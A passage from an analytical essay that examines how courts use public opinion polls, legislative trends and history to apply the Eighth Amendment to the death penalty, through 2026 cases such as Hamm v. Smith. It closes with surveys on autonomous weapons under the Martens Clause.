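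Classroom studies have other weaknesses. Students choose to take a course on the death penalty, and after forty hours with a teacher they may know which answer the teacher would like. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion*, compared students in a death penalty class with a control group at the beginning and end of a semester. The control group helps rule out news events as the cause of a change in opinion, but not the teacher's influence. Students in the study who began with retributive views kept them, however much they learned.

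Information about wrongful convictions may work differently. In the experiment described in *Executing the Innocent*, support fell at every point on the scale from strong opposition to strong support after people read about them. The researchers thought it likely that many of their subjects were retributivists. If so, the result counts against Marshall's prediction that such people would not change their views. A likely explanation is that people who want murderers to get what they deserve care whether an innocent person might be executed, even though Sellin's murder rates are irrelevant to them.

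Other experiments show that facts do not always push opinion the way Marshall expected. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students on both sides of the death penalty debate mixed evidence about deterrence. The information polarized them, as Daily Kos' *Studies on the death penalty* notes. Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz later reported that white Americans became more favorable to the death penalty when they learned that it falls disproportionately on African Americans. But in *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment and ran a second study with a nationally representative sample, and found no such effect in either.

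A July 2026 survey raises a more serious difficulty for Marshall, because many Americans now believe much of what he wanted them to learn. In *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, Oliphant and Cerda (2026) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults. Fifty-nine percent said the death penalty does not deter serious crime, and 73 percent saw some risk of executing an innocent person, yet 66 percent favored it. At least 39 percent of adults (66 + 73 − 100), or about six in ten supporters, must therefore both favor the penalty and see that risk. By the same arithmetic, at least a quarter of all adults favor the penalty while believing that it does not deter.

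Saying that "some risk" exists is very different from studying actual wrongful convictions, so a defender of Marshall could reasonably reply that these people are still not fully informed. But Marshall never said how much a fully informed person knows, so his defenders could give the same reply after any disappointing result. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022) returned to his claim about informed people in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*. Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined whether the amount of detail people receive makes a difference in *Does depth of information matter?*

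Campaigners are more confident. Abraham Bonowitz, who runs Death Penalty Action, told *Newsweek* in November 2026, "The more you know about capital punishment, the less you like it" (Miller 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). Education levels offer a rough check on this claim. In the Pew survey, support was 71 percent among people with a high school education or less and 52 percent among those with postgraduate degrees. Almost all of that difference came from Democrats, whose support fell from 60 to 36 percent as education rose. Among Republicans, support was between 81 and 87 percent at every level of education. A degree is not the same as knowledge of the death penalty, but if learning changed people's views regardless of their values, we would expect at least some effect in both parties.

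The prediction that people know little about the death penalty has held up best. The prediction that information reduces support for it has held in several experiments, mostly with students and for a limited time. None of these experiments comes close to showing that an informed American public would find the death penalty unacceptable.

### From a general question to a particular case

Respondents can also lack information about the kind of case a question covers. In the *Atkins* polls, for example, they had to imagine the defendant. Researchers can test how much this matters by describing a crime and asking people to decide the sentence.

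In the 1990s, the psychologist Norman Finkel and his colleagues studied the juvenile death penalty by giving mock jurors written murder cases in which the defendant's age varied. The jurors were less willing to choose death for the younger defendants. This design avoids Scalia's objection to the sentencing statistics in *Stanford*, because the researcher decides how many juveniles and adults the jurors see and can make the crimes identical.

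The results have the same limit as many of the *Atkins* polls, since they may show only that people treat youth as a reason for mercy, not that they want a ban. Mock jurors also know that nobody will be executed, and many never have to deliberate with eleven other people.

Ordinary polls show similar shifts when the pollster names a crime or a defendant. In figures published by the magazine The Argument, 63 percent of men and 52 percent of women supported capital punishment as an option for "serious crimes" in general. For rape, support was 50 percent among men and 56 percent among women.

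Support for execution can be lower in a specific case than for murder in general, even when the crime is far worse than most murders. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. In an October 2026 poll, 52 percent of Americans supported executing him, according to NPR's *Amid talk of public execution, public opinion on death penalty is split* (2026). That is 14 points below the share who favored the death penalty for murder in Pew's July survey. Different question formats may account for some of the gap. The government had also just proposed to livestream his execution, which 80 percent opposed, and that may have affected people's answers about the execution itself.

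### When life without parole is an option

Pollsters can also change the answer by offering another punishment, without describing any case. Gallup has sometimes asked whether death or life imprisonment "with absolutely no possibility of parole" is the better penalty for murder. In 1985, 56 percent chose death and 34 percent chose life, according to Prison Legal News' *Majority of Americans Now Favor Life Imprisonment Over Death Penalty*. Gallup's later results stayed close to even for several years, with 47 percent for death and 48 percent for life in 2006, and 50 and 45 percent in 2014. By October 2019, 36 percent chose death and 60 percent chose life. Journalists still cited that result in October 2026.

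The wording offers respondents an alternative and also assures them that the prisoner will never get out, which people who distrust parole boards may not otherwise believe. To that extent it resembles Marshall's experiment, but it gives respondents a single fact instead of a semester of instruction.

Some voters prefer life imprisonment to the death penalty but still oppose abolishing it, so opponents of the death penalty are mistaken when they treat that preference as a rejection of executions, as they sometimes do. Death Penalty Focus' *New poll finds majority favor LWOP over death penalty* reported on a 2018 Quinnipiac University poll in which voters favored the death penalty by 58 to 33 percent when the question offered no alternative, but preferred life without parole to it by 51 to 37. They also opposed abolishing the death penalty nationwide by 64 to 31 percent, so at least 15 percent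 of them must have preferred life without parole and still wanted to keep the death penalty. Of the three questions, the one about abolition is closest to what a court must decide when it considers whether the Constitution forbids a punishment, and it produced the least support for the challengers.

Gallup's yearly question does not mention an alternative to the death penalty. In October 2026, 49 percent of adults favored the death penalty for convicted murderers and 45 percent opposed it. Support was below 50 percent for the first time since 1971, as Jones (2026) reported in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*. It had peaked at 80 percent in 1994 and was 52 percent in 2025, according to the Catholic Standard's *Poll* (2026). The interviews began the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike by lethal injection, but the drop since 2025 is too small to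 attribute to that news with confidence. Gallup called the 2025 and 2026 results statistically similar, and a simple random sample of 1,200 people, the size of Gallup's, has a margin of error of almost 3 points.

The long decline in support is real, though uneven. Between 2000 and 2026, support fell from 61 to 39 percent among Americans under 30, and by 28 points to 28 percent among Democrats (Urell 2026, *Support for the Death Penalty Falls to Lowest Point Since 1966*). Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, told NPR that wrongful death sentences had helped to change people's minds. Her organization counts 203 people exonerated since 1972 after being sentenced to death. If she is right, learning about these cases has turned some people against the death penalty, as Marshall predicted. But crime also fell over much of the period, which may explain some of the decline,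 and the exonerations alone may not explain the partisan difference, since Republicans could read about the same cases as Democrats.

Pew found 66 percent support for the death penalty in July, and Gallup found 49 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from how the pollsters reached people. Gallup interviews by telephone, while Pew now works mostly online. When Pew ran both kinds of survey at nearly the same time in 2019 and 2020, Oliphant and Cerda write, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. A YouGov poll from May 2026 seems to fit this explanation too. It found 49 percent in favor, the same as Gallup, but only 26 percent opposed. Among people who took a side, 65 percent were in favor, compared with 67 percent in Pew's survey and 52 percent in Gallup's. Nobody knows for certain whether people are more honest online or with an interviewer. A lawyer could cite a respectable 2026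 poll to show that most Americans support the death penalty, or another to show that they do not.

### Who chooses the information

Under Marshall's standard, the law depends on what people would think after learning the facts, so whoever selects the facts has some control over the law. Better experiments cannot remove this problem.

*Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010) reports an experiment in which each of 187 undergraduates received material for only one side of the death penalty debate. Earlier researchers had assumed that an objective set of facts about the death penalty exists, and had studied only how those facts affected its supporters. In this experiment, students who had opposed the death penalty became significantly less opposed, while supporters did not change significantly. Information can therefore move people toward the death penalty, depending on what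 they read. The sample was small and included only students, but most of the evidence for Marshall's hypothesis has the same limits.

Marshall's opinions contain an example from outside the laboratory. A year after *Furman*, the economist Isaac Ehrlich reported that each additional execution might have saved eight lives, and the federal government relied on his study in *Gregg*. Marshall answered that Ehrlich's result disappeared when other researchers left out the last five years of his data, and that the study was of little, if any, use. He had good reasons, but someone had to decide whether a fully informed citizen of 1976 would know about Ehrlich's estimate, the criticism of it, or both, and Marshall made that decision himself.

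Deliberative polling, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to take that decision away from any one side. The organizers question a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a weekend on the subject. They also send them briefing materials, which an advisory group whose members hold opposing views has checked for balance. Participants discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators and question experts from each side. At the end, they answer the original questions again.

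The first such event took place in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain met to discuss crime. Beforehand, 57 percent thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime. By the end of the weekend, 38 percent did. Such a large change in three days suggests that an ordinary poll had not measured the participants' considered view, although it does not show how long the new view lasted.

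For a court, the method has advantages over a lecture course or a lawyer's list of polls. Opposing lawyers could draft the briefing materials together, much as they sometimes agree on facts before a trial, and could include Ehrlich's study alongside the criticism of it. The people who accept an invitation may differ from those who stay at home, as the Massachusetts judges objected in *Trainor*, but the organizers have both groups' first answers and can compare them. If public conscience emerges from open deliberation, as Sparrow believes, this kind of evidence would also be better than a telephone poll.

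Someone has to choose the advisory group, and the group has to decide what counts as relevant. Its members might agree on murder rates and exonerations but disagree about whether participants should hear from a victim's family. A deliberative poll also would not apply quite the standard that Marshall proposed. Participants who believe that murderers deserve to die may still believe it after becoming better informed. Their answers would count in the final result, whereas Marshall ruled out retribution before asking what the public would think.

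## Objections to letting present opinion decide what a right forbids

A court could learn from a deliberative poll, at best, what most people think after hearing both sides. But the prisoners who invoke the Eighth Amendment have often committed terrible crimes, and a well-informed majority may detest them as much as an ignorant one. A bill of rights is partly meant to protect minorities from what the majority wants. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely therefore argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that it made no sense for judges to enforce a bill of rights by consulting "the value judgments of the majority". A judge who did so would allow a cruel punishment if most people favored it, and would strike down only punishments that most people opposed, which legislators have probably abolished already.

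Ely's objection that majority opinion cannot protect people from the majority overlooks that national and local majorities can differ in a federal country. In *Coker*, Georgia was the only state that still allowed the death penalty for raping an adult, so a national consensus protected a prisoner from a local majority. This is the best answer to Ely, but it doesn't help a prisoner whose execution most people in every state would support.

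The U.S. Supreme Court gave another answer in *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, writing that consensus is "not dispositive" because the justices also judge for themselves whether a punishment is excessive. In principle, they could protect someone whom nearly every state wanted to execute, though no case from 1977 to 2010 required them to.

### Popular punishments in other courts

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a popular punishment in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978). In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing island, ordered three strokes of the birch for Anthony Tyrer, a 15-year-old who had assaulted a senior pupil at his school. Two policemen held him over a table while a third struck him. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids "degrading" punishment. The island's attorney general argued that birching could not be degrading because it did not outrage local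 people, many of whom wanted to keep it as a deterrent.

In Tyrer v. United Kingdom, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Tyrer by six votes to one. The judges doubted that support for birching meant people thought it was not degrading, since supporters might expect the degradation itself to deter crime. The same doubt applies to any poll that asks whether people favor a punishment when the legal question is whether it is cruel.

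But the judges did consider outside opinion. They called the Convention "a living instrument" and wrote that the commonly accepted standards of European penal policy had influenced them. In effect, they relied on a European majority to overrule a local one, much as the justices had relied on the rest of the country to overrule Georgia. Ely could still object that Tyrer might have lost if most of Europe had birched its teenagers.

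South Africa's Constitutional Court came closer to Ely's position in *S v Makwanyane* (1995), when all eleven judges voted to strike down the death penalty for murder. Arthur Chaskalson, the court's president, was willing to assume that most South Africans supported it for the worst murders. But he wrote that the judges had to decide what the constitution allowed, and that nobody would need a constitutional court if public opinion were decisive. He added that the country had given judges the power to review laws in order to protect people who could not protect themselves through politics, including "the social outcasts and marginalised people of our society".

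Chaskalson accepted that public opinion might have some relevance, but he relied on the rights to life and dignity and on how arbitrarily courts imposed the death sentence. Rehnquist's argument from democracy has some force here, because eleven unelected judges overrode what they took to be the public's wishes. It has less force than it would in the United States, because the politicians who negotiated South Africa's interim constitution had deliberately left the death penalty for the new court to decide.

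In India, judges have used public feeling to justify executions. The Supreme Court upheld the death penalty in *Bachan Singh* (1980) for the "rarest of rare" cases and warned judges not to become "oracles or spokesmen of public opinion". Three years later, in *Machhi Singh*, it held that death is appropriate when a crime so shocks the community's "collective conscience" that people expect judges to impose it. In 2005 it upheld a death sentence for Mohammad Afzal, for his part in the 2001 attack on parliament, and wrote that only capital punishment would satisfy society's collective conscience. The judges inferred this from the gravity of the attack, without measuring what Indians thought.

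Justice S. B. Sinha criticized such reasoning in *Bariyar* (2009), a kidnapping and murder case in which the court reduced a death sentence to life imprisonment. He wrote that people's perception of a crime is not a fact about the crime or the criminal, and that public opinion should play no role in capital sentencing. He saw cases in which the public overwhelmingly wants an execution as the real test of whether a court respects the constitution. Not all judges followed him, and in 2017 the court again invoked the collective conscience when it upheld death sentences for the gang rape and murder of a student in Delhi.

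A poll would at least have let Afzal's lawyers check the court's claim about India's collective conscience. It would not have helped him much, because a survey about one notorious defendant mostly measures how people reacted to the news. The American justices have considered opinion about whole classes of offenders and used it to limit punishment, which is much safer. But if public opinion can also remove a protection, an American prisoner could, like Afzal, be executed to satisfy it.

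### A consensus that a court cannot easily undo

Once the Supreme Court forbids a punishment that most states reject, legislators have little reason to authorize it and juries cannot impose it. A judge who looks again twenty years later will find few statutes and no verdicts in favor of the punishment, but the Court's own ruling will have produced much of that evidence.

Mascetti (2026), in *Evolving Standards Under Pressure*, objects that the Court can turn what may be a temporary political judgment into a permanent ban. Scalia raised the same problem in *Atkins* when he quoted O'Connor's warning about trends, and later critics compare the doctrine to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. A prisoner who loses can hope that opinion will move in his favor. Dorf (2026), in *How Should SCOTUS Read one of the Few Provisions of Federal Law*, notes that *Atkins* essentially overturned *Penry*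 after only 13 years, but a state that loses cannot get the ruling reversed as easily.

One common reply is that every constitutional right binds later majorities. A state cannot bring back segregated schools by proving that its voters now want them. Mascetti accepts this for other rights. Critics of the doctrine answer that the justices inferred the limit on punishment from what legislators had done, so they should take it into account when legislators do something else. That seems right if the justices based their decision on the count of legislatures, but a new count matters much less if they would have reached the same result through their own judgment alone.

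A stronger reply is based on the consequences of mistakes. If the Court keeps a ban that the public no longer supports, the state has to imprison for life some people it would have liked to execute. If the Court lifts a ban by mistake, some of those people will be dead before anyone can correct it. This is a good reason to demand more evidence for removing a protection than for adding one, but not to ignore the evidence.

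Polls have an advantage over statutes and verdicts here, because people can still tell a pollster what they think of a punishment after a ruling has barred every state from using it. The Argument's figures, for instance, include support for capital punishment for rape, which the Court has forbidden since 1977 where the victim is an adult. Amar and Amar had suggested using polls this way.

### The new laws on child rape

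State legislators have also shown it by passing laws their states cannot yet enforce. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that no state may execute a person for raping a child who did not die. Since 2023, seven states have enacted laws that allow such executions, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Crimes Punishable By Death*. The table combines the center's dates with details from Mascetti's reading of the statutes.

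| State | Governor signed | Age of victim | Notable provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | May 2023 | Under 12 | Eight of twelve jurors can recommend death |
| Tennessee | May 2024 | Under 13 | Jurors must agree unanimously on death |
| Idaho | March 2025 | 12 or under | Includes sexual contact without penetration; death requires three aggravating circumstances |
| Arkansas | April 2025 | 13 or under | Requires a further factor, such as serious injury, a deadly weapon or an earlier rape conviction |
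| Oklahoma | May 2025 | Under 14 | Extends an older penalty for repeat offenders to first offenses |
| Alabama | February 2026 | Under 12 | Includes sexual torture |
| Mississippi | April 2026 | Under 12 | Eight of twelve jurors can impose death, though the judge may choose life |

Some of these legislators openly wanted to contest *Kennedy*. Florida's statute states that the case was wrongly decided, and its sponsor added a sentencing hearing on aggravating and mitigating factors so that the law would survive a new challenge, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida cases seeking death penalty for child sex abuse could test precedent*. All five justices in the *Kennedy* majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters, Roberts, Thomas and Alito, remain. In December 2023 prosecutors in Lake County, Florida, announced the first case in which they would seek death under the new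 law. The defendant pleaded guilty and received life without parole, so no jury had to decide whether a death sentence was warranted.

A federal judge has already argued that state laws allowing the death penalty for sexual offenses against children change the constitutional position. In the summer of 2026, Judge Joshua Divine of the Eastern District of Missouri sentenced a man to 20 years for receiving child sexual abuse material. Vega (2026) reports in *Judge tests ‘evolving standards of decency’ doctrine* that Divine added an opinion that Supreme Court precedent does not bar the death penalty for sexual offenses against children. He pointed out that at least six states, almost a quarter of those that keep capital punishment, had passed such laws in three years. Nobody in the case faced execution, so the opinion did not decide the question, but other judges may use the argument.

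The count of states does not yet support Divine. Six states allowed the death penalty for raping a child in 2008, and Oklahoma is on both that list and the newer one. If the other five have kept their laws, twelve states now allow it and 38 do not. That means 76 percent of states do not allow it, down from 88 percent in 2008 but still well above the 60 percent that sufficed in *Atkins*.

The direction of change helps him more. Stevens relied on 16 new laws in 13 years, while these seven took about three years, roughly twice the pace, and all moved the same way. Louisiana's highest court had used the same argument in *Kennedy*, noting that four states had followed Louisiana since 1997, but it did not persuade the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices would find it harder to dismiss a larger and faster trend without admitting that only trends toward leniency count.

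The new laws are hard to interpret as evidence of moral opinion, because legislators could vote for them without facing an execution soon. Not all the states acted independently, either. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to seek the reversal of precedents that limit capital punishment. A Mississippi representative said that his state's law resulted from the administration's efforts, according to Death Penalty Focus' *In brief* (2026). Seven legislatures that respond to one campaign are weaker evidence than seven that reach the same conclusion separately. This objection has limits, though, because organized groups also campaigned for the laws that Stevens counted.

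Alito's old point, however, suggests that the number of such laws may understate support for them. *Kennedy* makes them unenforceable for now, so some legislators who favor them may not have bothered to vote on one. In 2025 a South Carolina representative introduced a bill that would let courts impose the sentence but would delay any execution until the Court overturned *Kennedy*. The bill closely resembles the delayed statute that Amar and Amar had proposed.

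### Whether decency can become more severe

Warren's phrase "the progress of a maturing society" assumes that society will become more humane. The majority in *Kennedy* relied on that assumption when it wrote that "full progress and mature judgment" require states to limit the death penalty to the worst crimes.

Public opinion on punishment can become harsher as well as more lenient. Americans revived the death penalty after *Furman*, and support for it in Gallup's polls did not peak until 1994. A test that only measures opinion therefore has to allow the protection to shrink as well as grow. Anyone who wants it only to grow has to argue that leniency is morally better, and counting states cannot establish that.

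Because the Eighth Amendment only limits punishment, supporters of the new laws need to show only that the old consensus against executing child rapists has gone, not that a consensus now favors it. This is much easier, since an evenly divided country has no consensus either way. The justices would then have to rely on their own judgment, and in *Kennedy* they gave reasons that no poll or statute can refute. They wrote that a child who must testify repeatedly in a capital case may suffer further harm, and that children's testimony can be unreliable. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Mississippi Enacts New Capital Sexual Battery Law* adds that social workers and groups that help victims of sexual assault had warned the Court that the penalty would put children in more danger.

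Mascetti objects that the justices had not used such considerations in earlier cases and that weighing them is a job for legislators. *The Court Must Keep Kennedy* (Doane, 2025) argues that the decision should stand despite the new laws. The law professor Alexandra Klein, quoted in Death Penalty Focus' *While we're on the subject…*, returns to Ely's worry. She observes that people who sexually assault children are "targets of universal revulsion" and warns that changing the standard out of outrage weakens the protection for everyone. Hers is the strongest argument for keeping *Kennedy*, and it holds only if public opinion does not decide what the right forbids.

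### Judges who choose their evidence

A judge who wants a particular result will usually find some evidence of public opinion that supports it. Vega notes that the United States carried out more executions in 2025 than in any year for nearly two decades. But in October 2026, support for the death penalty fell below half in Gallup's yearly poll. A judge could cite the executions as evidence that the country is becoming harsher, or the poll as evidence of the opposite.

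What a court chooses to count matters just as much. In *Kennedy*, the Louisiana Supreme Court counted states that allowed execution for any crime short of murder, and found 14 among the 38 with the death penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court counted only states that allowed it for child rape, and found six. Both counts were honest, but they measured different things, and the Eighth Amendment does not specify which one a court should use.

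Mascetti wants the justices always to follow the direction of legislative change, as they did in *Atkins*. A fixed rule would help, because the justices would have to accept it before they knew whom it favored. But someone would still have to decide when a trend begins and how many states make one. A more practical reason to rely on a published count is that other people can check it, as they can check the polls in Rehnquist's appendix, whereas they can't check a justice's private sense of decency.

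Originalists, who hold that judges should apply the Constitution as people understood it when they adopted it, propose a more drastic solution. If the meaning of "cruel and unusual" has not changed since 1791, today's opinions are irrelevant and judges cannot pick among them. In *Textualism and the Eighth Amendment*, Judge Thomas Hardiman of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia points out that Warren's famous sentence was unnecessary to the decision in *Trop* and that the Court did not mention it again for ten years. He also argues that the test gives judges almost unlimited discretion.

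### The Supreme Court's turn to history

The Court moved in this direction in *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019). Russell Bucklew, a Missouri prisoner, argued that lethal injection would cause him extreme pain because a rare disease had filled his head and throat with tumors. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for a five-justice majority, looked to the punishments that Americans considered cruel and unusual when they adopted the Amendment. These included disemboweling and other methods that added terror, pain or disgrace to death and had long fallen out of use. Gorsuch wrote that the Amendment did not guarantee a painless death, and that a prisoner who objected to one method had to identify a feasible and less painful alternative. Breyer objected in dissent that this requirement turned a categorical ban into a conditional one, as *Eighth Amendment* (2019) recounts.

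In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Court relied little on national consensus or the founding era. Brett Jones had killed his grandfather at 15 and received life without parole. Earlier decisions had required judges to consider a young murderer's age before imposing that sentence, and Jones argued that the judge also had to find him permanently incorrigible. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for a majority of five, disagreed. He read the earlier decisions narrowly and wrote that he was not overruling them.

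The Court looked to history again in *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024). The Oregon city fined people who camped on public land and could jail those who kept doing it, including people with nowhere else to sleep. Gorsuch, this time writing for six justices, held that the Amendment concerns the kinds of punishment a government may impose, not what it may treat as a crime, and that fines and short jail terms are neither cruel nor unusual. Long practice supported the city, as *Law, Politics, and the Eighth Amendment* (Stinneford, 2024) traces such laws through American and English history to at least the fourteenth century.

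None of these decisions overruled *Atkins*, and neither did the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), which some people had expected to weaken it. Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner convicted of a murder in 1997, scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on five IQ tests. Alabama required an IQ of 70 or below for a finding of intellectual disability. A federal trial judge noted that, given the margin of error on the lowest score, Smith's IQ could have been as low as 69. The judge considered this alongside evidence of how Smith coped in daily life and found that he had an intellectual disability. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide how courts should assess several IQ scores together.

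On May 21, 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in one sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning it should not have taken the case. It did not rule on IQ scores or the Eighth Amendment. The decision in Smith's favor stands, so Alabama cannot execute him, and *Atkins* remains the law.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the dismissal, partly because Alabama had never asked the lower courts to adopt the methods it now proposed. Alito dissented and would have sent the case back to have the scores reconsidered. Thomas joined his whole opinion, and Roberts and Gorsuch joined most of it. Alito referred to the "purported" consensus in *Atkins*, but his objection was to how the lower courts had applied the decision.

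Thomas also wrote a solo dissent. He argued that the Amendment forbids only cruel methods of punishment, so a prisoner's intelligence is irrelevant, and he called on the Court to overrule *Atkins*. In a footnote, he wrote that the Court "has stopped using" the evolving-standards approach, and cited six decisions from 2019 to 2022 and from 2024.

The list is weaker evidence than he suggests. None of the six results depended on whether a national consensus protected a class of offenders. *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), for example, concerned the questioning of jurors and the exclusion of evidence at the trial of the Boston Marathon bomber. In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the justices sent the case back to the state courts, saying that a prisoner with dementia might be too impaired to execute. Still, the Court's long silence about the test is probably significant. Mascetti, citing Ryan,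 dates the last mention to 2017.

Scholars disagree about how much has changed. SCOTUSblog observed that only Alito mentioned evolving standards in more than two hours of argument in *Hamm*, and only once, but that the justices seemed united in accepting *Atkins* as the starting point. Vladeck (2026), in *257. Public Executions and the Eighth Amendment*, sees a real break since Justice Kennedy retired in 2018, citing the plan to livestream the execution of Nidal Hasan. Americans abandoned public executions long ago, and a large majority opposed this one. Under the older approach that history would probably have decided the case, but a judge who looks to 1791 will find that crowds regularly watched hangings.

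In *The Death of the Evolving Standards of Decency*, Ryan (2024) warns that abandoning the evolving standards test would endanger the bans on executing juveniles and people with intellectual disability, and would leave the Eighth Amendment without practical force. Forecasts about the test can be wrong, however. Steiker (2026) revisits an earlier article that imagined a future Court using the test to end the death penalty for ordinary crimes, and admits that a fair amount of it was wrong.

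How courts apply *Atkins* matters as much to prisoners as whether it survives. A month after *Hamm*, the justices declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner whom experts for both sides had found ineligible for execution (Totenberg, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*). In October they refused to stop the execution of another Texan, Jamal Howard, who also claimed an intellectual disability.

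### Whether history is less open to selection

Historical evidence has an advantage over polls and new statutes because nobody can create more of it to influence a pending case. The administration could encourage Mississippi to pass a law in 2026, but it cannot add a speech to the debates of 1788. A judge can still choose which speeches to quote, however. Thomas quoted Patrick Henry and one speaker at the Massachusetts ratifying convention to show what people feared before they adopted the Amendment. If a lawyer offered two outspoken politicians as a sample of public opinion today, Scalia would have treated them much as he treated the Catholic bishops. For the original meaning of "cruel", Thomas also cited a dictionary from 1828, published 37 years after the Amendment took effect.

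The word "unusual" is even more open to interpretation. In *Bucklew*, the Supreme Court took it to describe punishments that had fallen out of use. Pape argues that it meant "contrary to long usage", which would include anything new, and concludes that executions with nitrogen gas are unconstitutional. Bucklew had asked for nitrogen because he thought it would hurt less. It is also unclear whether a punishment must have fallen out of use by 1791 or whether later disuse counts. If it does, Hasan's lawyers could use the historical test as well, and judges would again have to examine what modern Americans do.

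The Washington Examiner's *The Supreme Court protected child rapists from execution. Two states said no* (2026) argues that the justices should abandon evolving standards for a historical approach, but concedes that some founding-era evidence on child rape counts against the conclusion most conservatives would expect. The New York Review of Books argues that a judge who respects "history and tradition" should accept changing standards, because American judges have read the clause that way since *Weems*. That is a fair reply to someone who relies on tradition, but it is weaker against Thomas, who cares about what the words meant in 1791 and regards the later decisions as mistakes.

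A judge who consistently applied the original meaning would have to accept punishments that now seem startling. In 1790 the first Congress punished theft with up to 39 lashes and perjury with an hour in the pillory. In a 1989 lecture, Scalia defended originalism as "the lesser evil" because it restrains judges from enforcing their own values, but he admitted that he could not imagine upholding a law that allowed flogging. That answer put a judge's sense of decency above the historical evidence. He later changed his mind and said that such a law would be stupid but constitutional, a position that follows the evidence but would let a state whip people even though hardly anyone in the country would now defend it.

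## Surveys about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars

A judge who distrusts modern opinion about punishment can look to what people thought in 1791, but this doesn't work for applying the Martens Clause to autonomous weapons, because nobody in 1899 had a view of weapons that pick their own targets. Finding out what the public conscience dictates about them requires consulting people who are alive now. Sparrow noted on the ICRC's law blog that many people think this is so difficult that it defeats the broad reading of the Clause. Campaigners have tried to do it mainly with polls.

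### The polls that campaigners cite

Human Rights Watch wrote in *Losing Humanity* that many people found the idea of machines killing without human supervision shocking. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested this in 2013 by having YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about the "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons. Thirty-nine percent strongly opposed the trend and 16 percent somewhat opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018), a report that argues for a ban under the Martens Clause. Carpenter used two labels, "robotic weapons" and "lethal robots", to see whether the name affected the answers.

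Carpenter (2013) reported in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* that opposition was highest among active-duty troops. Human Rights Watch put it at 73 percent and pointed out that soldiers know war firsthand. The figure deserves little weight because active-duty troops are well under 1 percent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 that matched the population would contain fewer than ten of them.

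Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. These explanations were the most useful part of the survey, because people can oppose a weapon for reasons unrelated to conscience, such as its cost. In an article for Good Authority, she reported that three of the four most common themes in opponents' comments were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One person wrote, "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack." Very few mentioned a robot uprising. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and almost none argued that machines might commit fewer war crimes.

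Carpenter later concluded that public opinion may be split but that the public conscience clearly favors caution. Her evidence is better than a percentage alone, but she warned on the blog Duck of Minerva that her analysis of 500 comments, all from Americans, was only preliminary. Her conclusion also depends on how she classified the reasons. She treated the wish to save soldiers as national self-interest, but most respondents don't know those soldiers, and wanting strangers to survive is an ordinary moral reason. If we count it as one, people on both sides were answering from conscience.

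In 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, a group that studies the ethics of robots, surveyed more than 1,000 people in 54 countries. Fifty-six percent opposed developing and using autonomous weapons. The sample averaged only about 20 people per country. In a 2018 survey of about 1,000 Belgians, 60 percent wanted their government to support a ban.

The polling company Ipsos ran the largest surveys. In January 2017 it interviewed 11,500 people online, and 56 percent opposed using autonomous weapons in war. Support was highest in India, at 60 percent, according to Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch commissioned a second poll in late 2018 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition it had helped found. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) reported that 61 percent were opposed, 22 percent in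 favor and 17 percent unsure.

Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that the campaign took the increase from 56 to 61 percent as a sign that public expectations of governments were rising. The second poll added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands, but these countries did not cause the increase, since the average for the other 23 is also 61 percent. The change in wording is a bigger problem, because respondents read about "autonomous weapons systems" in 2017 and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2018. It is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from adding "lethal".

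Ipsos did not weight the countries by population, so the 61 percent is also not an estimate of world opinion. It interviewed 576 people in India and 500 in Hungary. About six in ten people in these 26 countries live in India or China, and only 37 percent of the Indian respondents were opposed. Weighting the countries by population lowers opposition to about 53 percent.

Most respondents in the Ipsos and Open Roboethics polls opposed autonomous weapons, but in neither poll did a majority of all respondents choose the moral reason that best fits the word "conscience". Ipsos showed opponents a list of concerns, and 66 percent of those opponents, or about 40 percent of everyone surveyed, agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". In the Open Roboethics poll, 34 percent of all respondents objected because they thought humans should always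 make life-and-death decisions.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

When people answered those polls, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, according to Human Rights Watch. By 2026 autonomous drones had become an important part of Ukraine's defense against Russia, and far more people had used AI. Newer surveys are therefore better evidence of what the public thinks now, though pollsters still ask about rather different things.

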